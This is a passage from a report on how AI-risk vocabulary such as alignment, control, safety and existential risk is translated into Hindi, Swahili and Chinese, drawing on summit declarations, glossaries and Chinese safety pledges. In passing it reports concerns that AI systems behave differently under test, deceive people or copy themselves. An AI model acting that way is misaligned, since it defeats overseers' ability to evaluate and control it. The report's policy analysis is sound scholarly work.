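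The obvious calque for "alignment" is संरेखण (*saṃrekhaṇ*, "lining up together"), but this report found no dated Hindi text that uses it in the AI sense. Jagran uses the loanword एआई अलाइनमेंट (*eāī alāinmeṇṭ*) and immediately explains it as keeping the technology's aims and behaviour मानवीय इरादों के अनुरूप (*mānavīy irādõ ke anurūp*, "in keeping with human intentions"). Pairing the loanword with a paraphrase works well, except that the Hindi verb means to keep something in that state, which suggests that AI systems are already aligned.

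Hindi uses the Sanskrit word नियंत्रण (*niyantraṇ*, "restraint") for "control", and Jagran includes it in a list of concerns about AI. Indians know the word from official titles such as that of the नियंत्रक (*niyantrak*), or Controller, of Publications, who published the Commission's 2005 glossary. It therefore suggests an authority that keeps something within limits, which fits control over AI fairly well. No fixed phrase for loss of control turned up, but the Jagran report comes close when it says that people cannot fully understand and control how AI works. That sentence is in the present tense, although specialists usually treat loss of control as a future scenario.

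सुरक्षा (*surakṣā*, "protection") covers both safety and security, as a single word does in Malay and Chinese. Hindi speakers use it for road safety and for national security, and the context normally shows which they mean, but it may not when the subject is AI. Jagran mentions worries about एआई की सुरक्षा (*eāī kī surakṣā*, "the *surakṣā* of AI"), which could mean protecting people from AI or protecting AI from thieves. The editors evidently meant protecting people, because the English keywords they attached for search engines include "AI safety", but readers don't see those keywords. A pollster who asked urban Indians about एआई की सुरक्षा could not be sure which meaning respondents had in mind.

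"Existential risk" would be अस्तित्वगत जोखिम (*astitvagat jokhim*, "risk relating to existence"). No dated text with this phrase turned up either. Jagran prefers मानव सभ्यता के विनाश की आशंका (*mānav sabhyatā ke vināś kī āśaṅkā*, "fear of the destruction of human civilisation") and uses जोखिम only for the risks of AI companies' products.

### One warning in two languages

Warnings of this kind were frequent in autumn 2026. In September, CNA's *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026) reported one, about a week after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon made another. On 23 October, Alex Turner, who used to work at Google DeepMind, spoke at a conference in New Delhi. Jagran covered the talk in Hindi that evening, and EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026) covered it in English about six hours later, using a recording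 by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. The two reports were written separately, so differences between them come from what the journalists chose to include as well as from the languages.

| English report | Hindi report | Hindi put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| a chance of "one in three" | 33 प्रतिशत आशंका (*33 pratiśat āśaṅkā*) | a 33 per cent fear |
| AI "killing humanity" | मानव सभ्यता का विनाश (*mānav sabhyatā kā vināś*) | the destruction of human civilisation |
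| nobody would have to tell AI to do it | वह स्वत: खतरा बन सकता है (*vah svataḥ khatrā ban saktā hai*) | it can become a danger by itself |
| "It depends on what we do next" | फिलहाल (*filhāl*) | for now |
| companies should slow their largest training runs | (absent) | |

आशंका is the usual newspaper word for the probability of something bad, but it suggests some dread that "chance" does not. The change from "humanity" to "human civilisation" matters more. Civilisation could collapse and leave survivors, so the Hindi phrase is closer than the English to the technical concept of existential risk, which includes unrecoverable collapse. This is probably an accident, since the headline has AI finishing off इंसान (*insān*, "the human being"). The headline also omits the 33 per cent figure.

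The biggest difference is that Jagran omits Turner's call for a slower pace, which EconoTimes leads with alongside the estimate. Jagran reports that companies are racing ahead and that safety measures may not keep up, but without Turner's remedy the Hindi warning is closer to a forecast than to an argument for a policy. The Jagran report is otherwise detailed. It covers Turner's comparison of AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries, the worry that AI systems behave differently under test, and a comparison of AI agents with gig workers, who might reach a goal by a route nobody had imagined.

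Jagran's sister paper in Punjabi, a language related to Hindi, mistranslated a warning about AI when putting it back into English. Punjabi Jagran reported Coxon's warning under the headline *ਇਕ ਦਹਾਕੇ ’ਚ ਇਨਸਾਨਾਂ ਲਈ ਕਾਲ ਬਣ ਸਕਦੀ AI* (2026), which means that AI could become ਕਾਲ (*kāl*) for humans within a decade. The word can mean death or famine. It clearly means death here, but in its own English version of the headline, the paper wrote that AI could become "a famine for humans".

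### From "safety" to "impact"

The summits had dropped "safety" from their name before India's summit used "impact". Britain called the first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, the AI Safety Summit. The next was the AI Seoul Summit, and France held an AI Action Summit in 2025. India's AI Impact Summit was the fourth. Nolan (2026) points out in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was also the first in the Global South.

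An Indian minister of state presented the summit's new name at the UN in December 2025, in a speech published as *From Action to Impact* (Permanent Mission of India to the UN, 2025). The minister said the title captured exactly where the global conversation stood, because the world had recognised that AI was "no longer a speculative technology". The reasoning seems to be that once everyone accepts that AI is real, what matters is what it does for people. Of India's seven themes for the summit, only trustworthiness has much to do with danger. The others were skills, access, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources and economic growth.

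The event's Hindi name keeps the English word "impact" as इम्पैक्ट (*impaikṭ*), although the Press Information Bureau used प्रभाव (*prabhāv*, "effect, influence") in a subtitle. Both words are neutral, since an impact can be good or bad, but the declaration is less so.

### How the declaration words risk

The English text that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published does not contain the words "safety", "risk", "harm" or "control". One short section, "Secure and Trusted AI", deals with what might go wrong. It recognises "the importance of security in AI systems" and says it remains important to better understand "the potential security aspects", a mild term for dangers. On a strict reading of "security", the section covers hacking but not a system that escapes its makers' control.

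Nobody softened this wording at the summit itself, since the same section appears word for word in *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a draft that Council of the EU officials circulated on 10 February. The draft is labelled "revised" in its cover note, so governments may have argued about "safety" earlier.

A Hindi reader would not notice that "safety" had been dropped, because Hindi has one word for both safety and security. The heading becomes सुरक्षित और भरोसेमंद एआई (*surakṣit aur bharosemand eāī*), which someone could translate back as "Safe and Trustworthy AI", and "security" becomes सुरक्षा. Only this overlap gives the Hindi the broader meaning that the English leaves out, and the Hindi doesn't mention जोखिम (risk), खतरा (danger) or नियंत्रण (control) either. An Indian official working from the Hindi and a British one working from the English could sincerely disagree about whether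 their governments had endorsed AI safety.

The Hindi also has plain mistakes. The section's one practical product is the Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, tests and good practice. Vikaspedia calls it विश्वसनीय एआई सामान्य बातें (*viśvasnīy eāī sāmānya bātẽ*, "reliable AI ordinary matters"), with "commons" in brackets in Devanagari. The Hindi translates another commons, for sharing successful uses of AI, as points of general agreement. It also translates "scalable" practices as measurable ones and puts two Hindi words for "practices" side by side. These errors change what the declaration offers, and a reader without the English text could not correct them.

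### What people made of the change

The government presented the summit as a success for poorer countries. New India Samachar (2026), an official magazine, praised the declaration for advancing "AI for All" through equity, access and cooperation. It also celebrated a Guinness World Record for 250,946 people taking a pledge on responsible AI within 24 hours. *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026), from outside government, similarly welcomes a "decisive shift" from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits, though people who think the hazards are real will object to the word "theoretical".

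Supporters can also point to the number of governments that signed. News reports on 21 February gave the number as 86 countries, and the list on the foreign ministry's website has since grown to 90, plus the European Union and a UN agricultural fund. eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) noted that both the United States and China had signed. The United States and Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier.

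The main criticism of the declaration is that it commits its signatories to very little. Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (2026) reported that it contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI, only voluntary initiatives. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in about three pages. The summit's new name cannot explain this, because the 2023 Bletchley declaration was not binding either. But the Bletchley declaration did explicitly warn of catastrophic harm. The summits have since gained signatories and dropped that warning, and it is hard to tell whether gaining signatories required dropping it.

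Indian journalists took up the warning again that autumn. *When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity* (Warrier, 2026) quotes an interviewee who doubts the whole idea because "a long set of decisions" stands between an AI system and any effect in the real world. On this view, people keep control because each decision gives them a chance to stop. The argument is weaker if people hand those decisions to AI, and Turner complained in New Delhi that some researchers already use one AI system to check another's work instead of checking it themselves.

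Other sceptics distrust the people giving the warnings. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, say the heads of AI companies may have selfish reasons for supporting a slowdown, but argue that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. Their position is sensible, since someone who profits from a warning can still be right. Both pieces are in English, and no Hindi article turned up that weighs the arguments in the same way.

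## AI risk terms in Swahili

Several bodies share the work of setting technical terms in Swahili, while Hindi has one national commission for it. Tanzania's National Swahili Council (BAKITA) approves words on the mainland, and a sister council, BAKIZA, does the same in Zanzibar. Kenya has an association called CHAKITA, and the East African Community, a regional bloc, has a Kiswahili Commission (Kiswahili is the Swahili word for Swahili). Estimates of the number of speakers vary widely. The news site Quartz reports over 100 million, and the East African Community reports more than 250 million.

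### A fake mind, a virtual mind or a built one

Swahili has three common names for AI, all beginning with *akili* ("mind" or "intelligence"). One is *akili bandia*, in which *bandia* means "artificial" but also "counterfeit", as in *noti bandia* ("fake banknotes"). Wiktionary's entry for *akili bandia* defines it as AI, and Swahili Wikipedia's article on AI has the same title.

The second word in *akili mnemba* means "virtual". *Msamiati wa Teknolojia Dijitali* (Chimerah, Juma and colleagues, 2021), a lexicon of digital terms, uses *mnemba* for things that exist on a computer or that a computer simulates. A 2025 post about free AI tools on the *artificial intelligence* page of JamiiForums, a Tanzanian discussion site, uses *akili mnemba*.

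The *unde* in *akili unde* comes from *kuunda* ("to build"), a verb that Swahili linguists also use for coining terms. The name implies that someone made AI, but not that it is fake. Chimerah and colleagues chose it for their entry on AI, and Tanzanian newspapers used it in 2026. Mwananchi's July report *Akili unde yazua hofu kutumika shule za msingi, sekondari*, about pupils who copy their homework from chatbots, quotes a pupil and a teacher who both say *akili unde*. HabariLeo's November report *‘Wanataaluma wazingatie uadilifu matumizi akili unde’*, about a deputy minister's speech to accountancy graduates, uses "Akili Unde (AI)", although the deputy minister's quoted words include "AI" on its own. Kenyan usage may differ from these Tanzanian examples.

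There are rarer names too. A Swahili text for young people from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, has *umaizi bandia* ("artificial insight").

It is unclear whether the word *bandia* in *akili bandia*, a Swahili term for AI, makes the technology sound fraudulent. One JamiiForums user complains that the term loses the real meaning of AI and proposes *akili mbadala* ("alternative intelligence") instead. Another uses *akili bandia* for programs that generate false news, but switches to the English word "fake" to describe their output: "fake picha, fake video and fake sauti" (pictures, video and sound). The switch suggests that *bandia* did not convey fakery strongly enough for this writer.

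*Bandia* can also be neutral, meaning "artificial" without implying a counterfeit, like "false" in "false teeth". Jilala (2024) treats *akili unde* and *akili bandia* as synonyms in *Tathmini ya Matumizi ya Akili Unde Kama Nyenzo ya Kutafsiri Matini*, a Tanzanian study of AI as a translation tool. Jilala also uses *viumbe bandia* ("artificial creatures") for beings like the golem of Jewish legend, a clay man brought to life.

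The word *bandia* ("counterfeit") probably affects some listeners, but it isn't obvious how. A counterfeit mind could sound like a swindle, which would make people more suspicious, or like something not really intelligent, which would make a warning about its power harder to believe. A pollster could test this by asking half a sample about *akili bandia* and the other half about *akili unde*. We found no such test, so we don't know whether the choice of name affects answers to Swahili-language surveys about AI in Kenya and Tanzania.

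### Safety, control and censorship

*Usalama* ("safety") comes from *salama* ("safe"), but it also means security, as in the Swahili name of the UN Security Council. For the internet, Chimerah and colleagues distinguish the two by using *usalama mtandaoni* ("safety on the network") for what people do to stay safe online and *ulinzi mtandaoni* ("guarding on the network") for protecting devices and data from intruders. A writer could make the same distinction for AI, but a search found no Swahili text that does so.

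Mwananchi's *Elon Musk atoa angalizo kuhusu AI*, published on 26 July 2026, uses *usalama wa AI* ("safety of AI") in a context where it clearly means AI safety. The article reported Musk's forecast that AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity within five years. Musk wanted AI companies to discuss *usalama wa AI* regularly, tell each other about dangers and inspect systems before release.

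According to the same article, some experts fear that people will misuse powerful systems unless there are rules and *mifumo madhubuti ya udhibiti* ("firm systems of control"). *Udhibiti* here means something like regulation. In the lexicon, Chimerah and colleagues use it for legal "controls" on who may read stored data, but also for "censorship", in the entries on freedom of expression and opinion. A Kenyan blogger who hears that the government wants *udhibiti* of AI may therefore worry about the government before worrying about AI. The English word "control" is similarly ambiguous, but it doesn't normally mean censorship.

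We found no dated Swahili text with a term for alignment or existential risk, or with a fixed phrase for loss of control. A Mwananchi article reports a forecast of superhuman AI without terms for any of these concepts, then discusses jobs, cheating in exams and the gap between people who can afford computers and people who can't. It does not mention extinction or a system that people cannot stop.

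### Fifty-two words for digital rights

The lexicon began with an argument over Huduma Namba ("service number"), a $60 million identity card project that Kenya's government launched in 2019 to store the biometric data of nearly 50 million people. Nanjala Nyabola, a Kenyan researcher and political analyst who criticized the project, told Quartz that campaigners lacked the language to explain its implications to Kenyans who were not specialists or did not speak English.

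Nyabola used a Stanford University fellowship to bring together a team of Swahili scholars, including speakers of three regional dialects (Kiamu, Kiunguja and Kimvita) and of the standard Swahili that schools teach. Kimani Njogu, a leading Swahili linguist, ran online workshops for a year with scholars, journalists and experts in online terminology. They first defined English terms, then either adapted the English words or created Swahili ones.

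The result was 52 terms, each with a definition in both languages. "Algorithm" became *alogaridhimu*, a loanword with Swahili spelling. "Bot" became *mtambowavu*, a coinage from the words for "machine" and "net". "Deepfake" became the calque *ughushi mbizi* ("diving forgery"). This is vivid but loses the link to "deep learning", the technique that gave deepfakes the "deep" in their name. Chimerah and colleagues translate "deep learning" as *ufunzaji wa kina* ("teaching of depth"), which uses a different word for "deep".

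The lexicon's 52 terms cover surveillance, algorithmic bias, identity theft and revenge pornography, which are harms its intended readers might already face. They do not include alignment, AI safety, control or existential risk. Nyabola's team wanted people to be able to defend their rights against a government or a company, for example in arguments about identity cards, and a word for "alignment" would not have helped them do that.

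To get the terms into everyday conversation, the team made free flashcards for school and university students and worked with local media and the BBC's Swahili service. Njogu told Quartz that a term is useful only to the extent that people use it.

### A hundred terms from Google

Google's glossary is larger and involved more institutions. Ndichu (2025) describes how the company made it in *Google Launches AI Glossary for African Languages*. Google first compiled 100 terms that might come up in a conversation about AI. For Swahili, it then worked with Twaweza Communications, which organised round tables and a multi-day workshop. Participants came from the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya, Rwanda, Tanzania (including Zanzibar) and Uganda. They included BAKITA, BAKIZA, CHAKITA, UNESCO, an African language academy, Kenya's curriculum institute, several universities, journalists and AI experts.

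Ndichu, a language manager at Google, writes that this helped to build consensus, but gives no example of a disputed term or how the group settled one, so it is hard to tell how much power the language bodies had. The two projects may also have shared a member, since Rachael Ndichu wrote Google's account and the lexicon's ten contributors include a Rachael Ndichu-Ngugi.

After the Swahili version of its AI glossary, Google produced Zulu, Xhosa and Afrikaans versions with the Pan South African Language Board, an official body, and launched them in Johannesburg on 15 October 2025. The national boards for the three languages vetted the terms and aimed for clarity, consistency and acceptance rather than literal translation, according to *Bridging the language divide* (Mdlokovana, 2025). The boards took different approaches to "deepfake". *Google Launches AI Glossary in South African Languages*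 (Okeke, 2025) gives the Zulu as *ifihlabuwuwa*, a coinage that seems to start from the verb for hiding, and the Xhosa as *ideepfake*, the English word with a Xhosa prefix.

The entries that Google and journalists have publicised are technical or everyday terms. They include "chatbot" and "deepfake", and IT-Online, a South African news site, also lists "conversational AI", "hallucination" (a confident falsehood from an AI system), "active learning" and "noisy data". None of these accounts mentions alignment, AI safety, control or existential risk, which suggests, but does not prove, that the full list of 100 omits them too.

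### The human who fell out of the loop

The entry in Google's glossary closest to the idea of control is "human-in-the-loop". In policy documents, such as Indonesia's AI strategy, this usually means people can intervene in a system's decisions. The glossary's Zulu term is *inxumano yomuntu nomshini*. *AI-related buzzwords now in Afrikaans, Xhosa and Zulu*, an article in the South African newspaper *The Citizen*, translates this back into English as "a human-machine interaction".

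In back-translation, the Zulu phrase mentions a person and a machine but not the loop, and it doesn't suggest that the person can overrule the machine. The Citizen tells its readers that they may already have had such an interaction without realising it, and using a cash machine would count as one. A hospital that promised Zulu-speaking patients *inxumano yomuntu nomshini* in its diagnoses would be promising only that somebody uses the computer.

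The translators are not entirely to blame, because the glossary defines "human-in-the-loop" as "humans aiding the computer in making the correct decisions in building a model". This is a legitimate technical sense, in which people help to train a system, for example by labelling pictures, but it makes them assistants rather than supervisors. A translator who worked faithfully from this definition would have had no reason to include authority over the machine. The English definition can therefore determine what a term means in Zulu before translation begins.

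### Approved words that stay in the dictionary

Even a good term with official approval may never come into common use. Simbamwene, Philipo and Stephano (2024), in *Upokezi wa Istilahi za BAKITA katika Somo la Sayansi na Teknolojia*, studied how BAKITA's terms were received in Standard VI (sixth-year) science and technology lessons in Tanzanian primary schools. They read the syllabus, the textbook, teachers' plans and pupils' notebooks, and interviewed three teachers, three curriculum developers and three BAKITA terminologists.

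Some official terms had lost to words that people already knew:

| Official term that people avoided | Word they preferred | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| *tarakilishi* or *ngamizi* | *kompyuta* | computer |
| *kisimbuzi* | *king'amuzi* | television decoder |
| *nywila* | *neno la siri* ("secret word") | password |
| *simu mterezo* | *simu janja* ("clever phone") | smartphone |
| *ayani* | *chuma* | iron |

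Familiarity seems to matter more than where a word comes from. The English loanword *kompyuta* prevailed over two Swahili coinages, but the old Swahili word *chuma* prevailed over *ayani*, a loanword from English. One teacher told the researchers that unfamiliar terms were hard to explain to pupils, and preferred the old ones because they meant the same thing.

When television decoders and smartphones arrived, people needed names at once and made up *king'amuzi* and *simu janja*. BAKITA published its own terms only after the popular ones had caught on. Simbamwene and colleagues attribute the delay partly to a lack of money for printing and distributing terms. A curriculum developer complained that BAKITA's compilers ignore words already in use, so the official ones are in the dictionary but nobody speaks them. Competing official terms and spellings also confuse people. For example, BAKITA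 spells hydrogen *hidrojeni*, but the textbook spells it *haidrojeni*.

The study is small, and its categories are sometimes inconsistent. *Nywila*, for instance, appears both among the terms that succeeded because of how BAKITA formed them and among the terms that teachers do not use. The researchers read pupils' notebooks but interviewed no pupils. Still, the explanation from timing is plausible and fits the cases of the decoder and the smartphone well.

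Simbamwene and colleagues list *minyoo ya tarakilishi* ("computer worms") as an unused synonym of *virusi vya tarakilishi* ("computer viruses"). Security engineers distinguish the two because a worm spreads by itself, while a virus attaches itself to another program. Teachers who keep only the familiar word lose this distinction. The same could easily happen to the AI risk terms "alignment" and "control" if Swahili speakers came to use one word for both.

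*Akili unde* seems to have caught on, unlike *kisimbuzi*. It was in the lexicon in 2021, before ChatGPT gave most people a reason to need a name for AI, and newspapers were using it in headlines by 2026. The lexicon may have helped, though nobody has shown that journalists got the term from there. Swahili does not yet have settled terms for alignment and loss of control. If the study is right about timing, the first convenient phrase that a popular broadcaster uses may stick, even if BAKITA later approves a different one.

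### Words or internet access

In the column *As techies talk things AI we're coining Kiswahili lexicon for it*, Eyakuze (2023) comes close to saying that coining words is the wrong priority. Eyakuze contrasts technologists abroad, who were starting to talk about AI and consciousness, with Tanzanians, who were still working on Swahili words for "computer" and "artificial intelligence". The column also describes a deeper problem with internet access. Cheap phone packages covered social media but not the rest of the internet, so people could not check a claim they had received on WhatsApp, and a better phone package would help them more than a glossary.

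One reply comes from Nyabola's experience with Huduma Namba. People cannot object to a scheme that nobody can explain to them, and they may have to decide about it years before everyone has good internet access. Nyabola also argues that dropping English words into Swahili sentences as needed solves the problem only for that moment, while a lexicon gives people terms that build on one another. Kabelo Makwane, Google's director for South Africa, made a related point at the Johannesburg launch, saying that conversations about technology can seem "simply out of reach" to people who don't speak English (Musgrave, 2025).

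One of Eyakuze's own examples supports both sides. Many Tanzanians could afford only the cheap packages, so they thought that *mtandao* ("network"), a common word for the internet, meant only social media sites. A definition might have helped a little, but wider access would have helped more. The objection is strongest against a list published only on a website, since the BAKITA study suggests that few people will ever use it. It is weaker against 52 terms with flashcards and radio coverage, which presumably cost far less than connecting a district to the internet.

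### Google's part in the vocabulary

Google sells AI systems and is helping to choose the Swahili words that more than 100 million people may use to judge such systems. Its stated aims include growth as well as mitigating risks, and Ndichu worries that missing terminology can slow AI adoption. A company with that worry has more reason to explain chatbots than to popularise a phrase for machines that nobody can stop.

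There is no evidence that Google kept any term off the list or pressed the language bodies to choose flattering words, and the list includes unflattering terms such as "hallucination" and "deepfake". On the dataset's page, *AI Terminologies in African Languages* (2025), Google Research invites people to modify and translate the terms, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them. BAKITA could add "loss of control" to the list and publish its own edition.

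Nyabola and Njogu had argued that technology companies should take the lead in paying for this kind of work. Their team had little money, all of it from an American university. Without Google, the list would probably have been shorter or come out later, and terms introduced late tend to fail.

It is therefore more reasonable to worry about which concepts were chosen than about the Swahili words. Experts from five countries discussed what to call each item, but Google had already compiled the 100 items and their definitions. The Zulu term for "human-in-the-loop" shows how much a definition can shape a translation. A second list, compiled by people who do not sell AI, would address most of this problem at little cost.

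Coy, a philosopher at the University of Dar es Salaam, asks in the newspaper essay *AI and the growth of Kiswahili* who owns the growing collections of Swahili text and speech, who controls access to them and who profits. A free glossary helps Swahili speakers, but it also helps companies whose models need good Swahili.

### East Africa's trust mark

In July 2026 the East African Community took up both questions at a conference and festival in Bujumbura, Burundi. EAC Germany's *East Africa Puts Kiswahili at the Heart of the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026) reports that the member states committed to treating Swahili as part of their digital infrastructure and called for shared language datasets, African ownership of the data and a lasting mechanism for standardising AI terms. Such a mechanism could help with the delays in the BAKITA study, if it comes with money for distribution.

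The bloc's Kiswahili Commission also presented a new compendium of Swahili AI terms, developed with Google, UNESCO, BAKITA, BAKIZA and others, and asked for comments. The comment period is a chance to propose terms for alignment, loss of control and existential risk. Work on a separate English–Swahili AI dictionary, supported by UNESCO, had begun the year before. In May, Tanzania's information minister told parliament that BAKITA had opened discussions with UNESCO, Meta, TikTok and Google about expanding the use of Swahili online, according to allAfrica's *Makonda Sings Praises of Kiswahili* (2026).

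The most ambitious plan is the Kiswahili Trust Mark, or *Alama ya Uthibitisho wa Kiswahili* ("mark of certification of Swahili"), which the Commission is developing with the German development agency GIZ. Independent assessors would test how well AI models understand and use Swahili, and a public register would list the models that pass. Schools and ministries could then avoid systems that make mistakes like one Jilala found, in which software translated "It's raining cats and dogs" as *Kuna mvua paka na mbwa* ("There is rain, cat and dog").

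The Commission is consulting Google, among other institutions, about the mark. Google would then have helped write the terms and advised on the test for whether models use them, while also selling models that have to use them. This may be unavoidable, since few organisations know as much about language models, but it makes the assessors' independence important.

It is also unclear what the mark will certify. EAC Germany lists "cultural context and safety" among the standards, which could include the kind of safety that a benchmark in African languages already tests. *EAC pushes to embed Kiswahili into AI systems*, a report by the South African broadcaster Channel Africa, uses "cultural safety" instead, which sounds more like respect for local customs. A chatbot could respect those customs and still give a parent the wrong dose for a child's medicine. The consultations are due to continue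 into 2027, so there is time to specify which kind of *usalama* the mark covers.

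## Safety, loss of control and existential risk in Chinese

Writers in Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili mostly take their AI risk terms from English. China builds advanced models, and its officials and companies write their own documents about the risks, then publish English versions. Translation can therefore mislead American readers of Chinese policies as easily as Chinese readers of American essays.

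Most of the difficulty comes from 安全 (*ānquán*), written with the characters for "peaceful" and "whole". Like *usalama* in Swahili, it means both safety and security. The word appears twice on the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), with a different English translation each time. TC260 is the national standards committee for 网络安全 (*wǎngluò ānquán*, "network *ānquán*"), translated as "Cybersecurity", and its document is about 人工智能安全 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán*, "artificial intelligence *ānquán*"), translated as "AI Safety".

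Translators have used both "safety" and "security" for *ānquán* in texts about AI. In July 2024 the Communist Party's Central Committee called for oversight systems to ensure the *ānquán* of AI. The official English has "safety", where translations of some earlier documents had "security", according to *AI Safety in China*, a review of that year by the Beijing group Concordia AI. Two years later, President Xi Jinping asked four questions in a speech opening the World AI Conference in Shanghai. One was 安全如何保障 (*ānquán rúhé bǎozhàng*, "how is *ānquán* to be ensured?"), as printed in People's Daily (2026). Global Times' *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (2026) translates it as "how can security be ensured?" TC260 then presented Framework 3.0 as part of the search for answers to the four questions. The framework uses "safety" in English, so English readers see a different word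 from the one in Xi's question.

Chinese writers can narrow the meaning of *ānquán* by contrasting its different kinds. CAICT's blue book on AI safety governance (2026), from a think tank under the industry ministry, distinguishes AI *ānquán* from network and data *ānquán* on the grounds that AI risks take more forms and are harder to test for. This shows that the term covers more than keeping hackers out, but leaves its full scope undefined. In practice it can cover both security and safety. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project that deals with data leaks and hallucinations. An English-speaking engineer would probably call the first a security problem and the second a safety or reliability problem.

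### One pledge in two languages

In December 2024 the China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium that works under the industry ministry's guidance, published 人工智能安全承诺 (*réngōng zhìnéng ānquán chéngnuò*, "AI *ānquán* commitments"). Seventeen companies signed, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek. An English copy, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), lists DeepSeek as "DeepQuest", a literal translation of its Chinese name, so a search for "DeepSeek" won't find it in the list. The companies promised to put a team in charge of AI risk, test models before release, protect their data and infrastructure, tell the public what their models can't do, and pay for research.

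I could not find the full Chinese text of this pledge, but its successor, CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), was published in Chinese and English the following July. The English version keeps most of the pledge's English wording. The table shows the framework's Chinese text beside the English texts of both documents.

| Chinese, 2025 | Literal meaning | English, 2024 | English, 2025 |
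|---|---|---|---|
| 安全团队 (*ānquán tuánduì*) | *ānquán* teams | safety teams | security and safety teams |
| 安全风险基线 (*ānquán fēngxiǎn jīxiàn*) | *ānquán* risk baselines | safety risk baselines | security and safety risk baselines |
| 安全可靠性 (*ānquán kěkàoxìng*) | *ānquán* and reliability | safety and reliability | safety and reliability |
| 基础设施安全 (*jīchǔ shèshī ānquán*) | infrastructure *ānquán* | infrastructure security | infrastructure security |
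| 前沿安全研究 (*qiányán ānquán yánjiū*) | frontier *ānquán* research | frontier safety and security research | frontier safety and security research |

The translators chose "security" for *ānquán* when it referred to infrastructure and "safety" when it appeared with reliability. Elsewhere they increasingly used both words. This probably makes the English more accurate, but it also shows how much ambiguity the 2024 version had resolved for the reader. A company could plausibly set up an *ānquán* team by giving its cybersecurity department another job, whereas someone who read "safety teams" in the 2024 version would have expected something else.

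The English also seems to address a different audience. In Chinese, the companies' self-discipline is the key to 社会信任 (*shèhuì xìnrèn*, "society's trust"), while in English it is the key to the trust of the "international community". The sponsor's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and *Ānquán* Research Network", but its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which puts safety before development. The order may have been changed only to get a better abbreviation.

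The most important change is that the 2025 text dropped the only phrase about AI that people might be unable to control. Under the 2024 English text, companies should study "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots. Under the 2025 text, in both languages, they should study 滥用 (*lànyòng*, "misuse") in frontier fields. CAICT nevertheless advertised the attention to frontier risks as an addition.

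### Growing agreement or political security

Singer (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, sees the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and American developers. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* compares it with the Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies made at the 2024 AI summit in South Korea. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer to sign them. Both documents commit their signatories to openness about what models can do and to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some of the wording is identical. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* also finds that the Chinese pledge closely mirrors the Seoul one, but asks whether such moves are mostly talk.

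Singer also explains why the Chinese wording might differ from the foreign model even if the content were the same. Chinese policy ideas last longer if people can trace them to Chinese roots, so China often launches a domestic version in the Party's own terms before joining an international effort. In 2023, for example, it published a Global AI Governance Initiative about two weeks before signing the Bletchley declaration.

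The two pledges differ in substance, though. The Seoul signatories agreed to set red lines, meaning dangers they would not accept, and to plan what they would do if a model approached one. The Chinese pledge has only a risk "baseline" that each company sets for itself, but it has more on data, infrastructure and open-source models than the Seoul text. Singer suggests that red lines may have looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to help the economy.

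The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, thinks Singer's comparison relies too heavily on the shared vocabulary. It points to standards that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 主要安全风险 (*zhǔyào ānquán fēngxiǎn*, "main *ānquán* risks"). The list starts with violations of 社会主义核心价值观 (*shèhuì zhǔyì héxīn jiàzhíguān*, "core socialist values"), such as undermining national unity. Developers must red-team their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update the bank every month. A set of sample questions, sold as a supplement, presents promoting human rights as a possible threat to state power.

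Ten of the seventeen signatories had helped with the standards, which were in preparation well before the pledge. The China Media Project concludes that the companies probably understood *ānquán* in the pledge as the standards do, with political security first. It also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's recommended none and praised the government's work. Alibaba's named some, along with government-sponsored ones.

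These answers are good evidence of what Chinese developers must do before releasing a model, but weaker evidence of what they meant by a separate, voluntary pledge. The pledge's English text does not mention socialist values, and a company or regulator can worry about both political content and loss of control. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) quotes TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI, which put political content first among the risks but also call for caution about models that can deceive people or copy themselves.

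The China Media Project's view gained support when officials began turning those requirements into a more authoritative national standard, because the first draft left out the long-term risks. Carnegie's researchers do not really dispute this. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) write that political content has been the main reason for China's binding AI rules and probably will be in future. Singer's evidence is mostly about what Chinese experts and companies have added to the agenda, while the China Media Project's is about what the regulator enforces. Both can be right. A foreign negotiator who hears "AI safety" from a Chinese counterpart therefore needs to ask which of the two is meant.

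### Three things that can get out of control

The best evidence that the agenda has widened is the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which TC260 and China's computer emergency centre released on 15 September 2025. The first edition, released a year earlier, had no principle about loss of control, but the second added 可信应用、防范失控 (*kěxìn yìngyòng, fángfàn shīkòng*, "trustworthy use, guarding against loss of control"). *Shīkòng* combines "lose" with "control". Sheehan and Singer report that the framework's proposed remedies include circuit breakers and a "one-click control" for extreme situations.

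Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) reprints the main passages in both languages. CISS is a centre for international security at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The passages use control in three ways:

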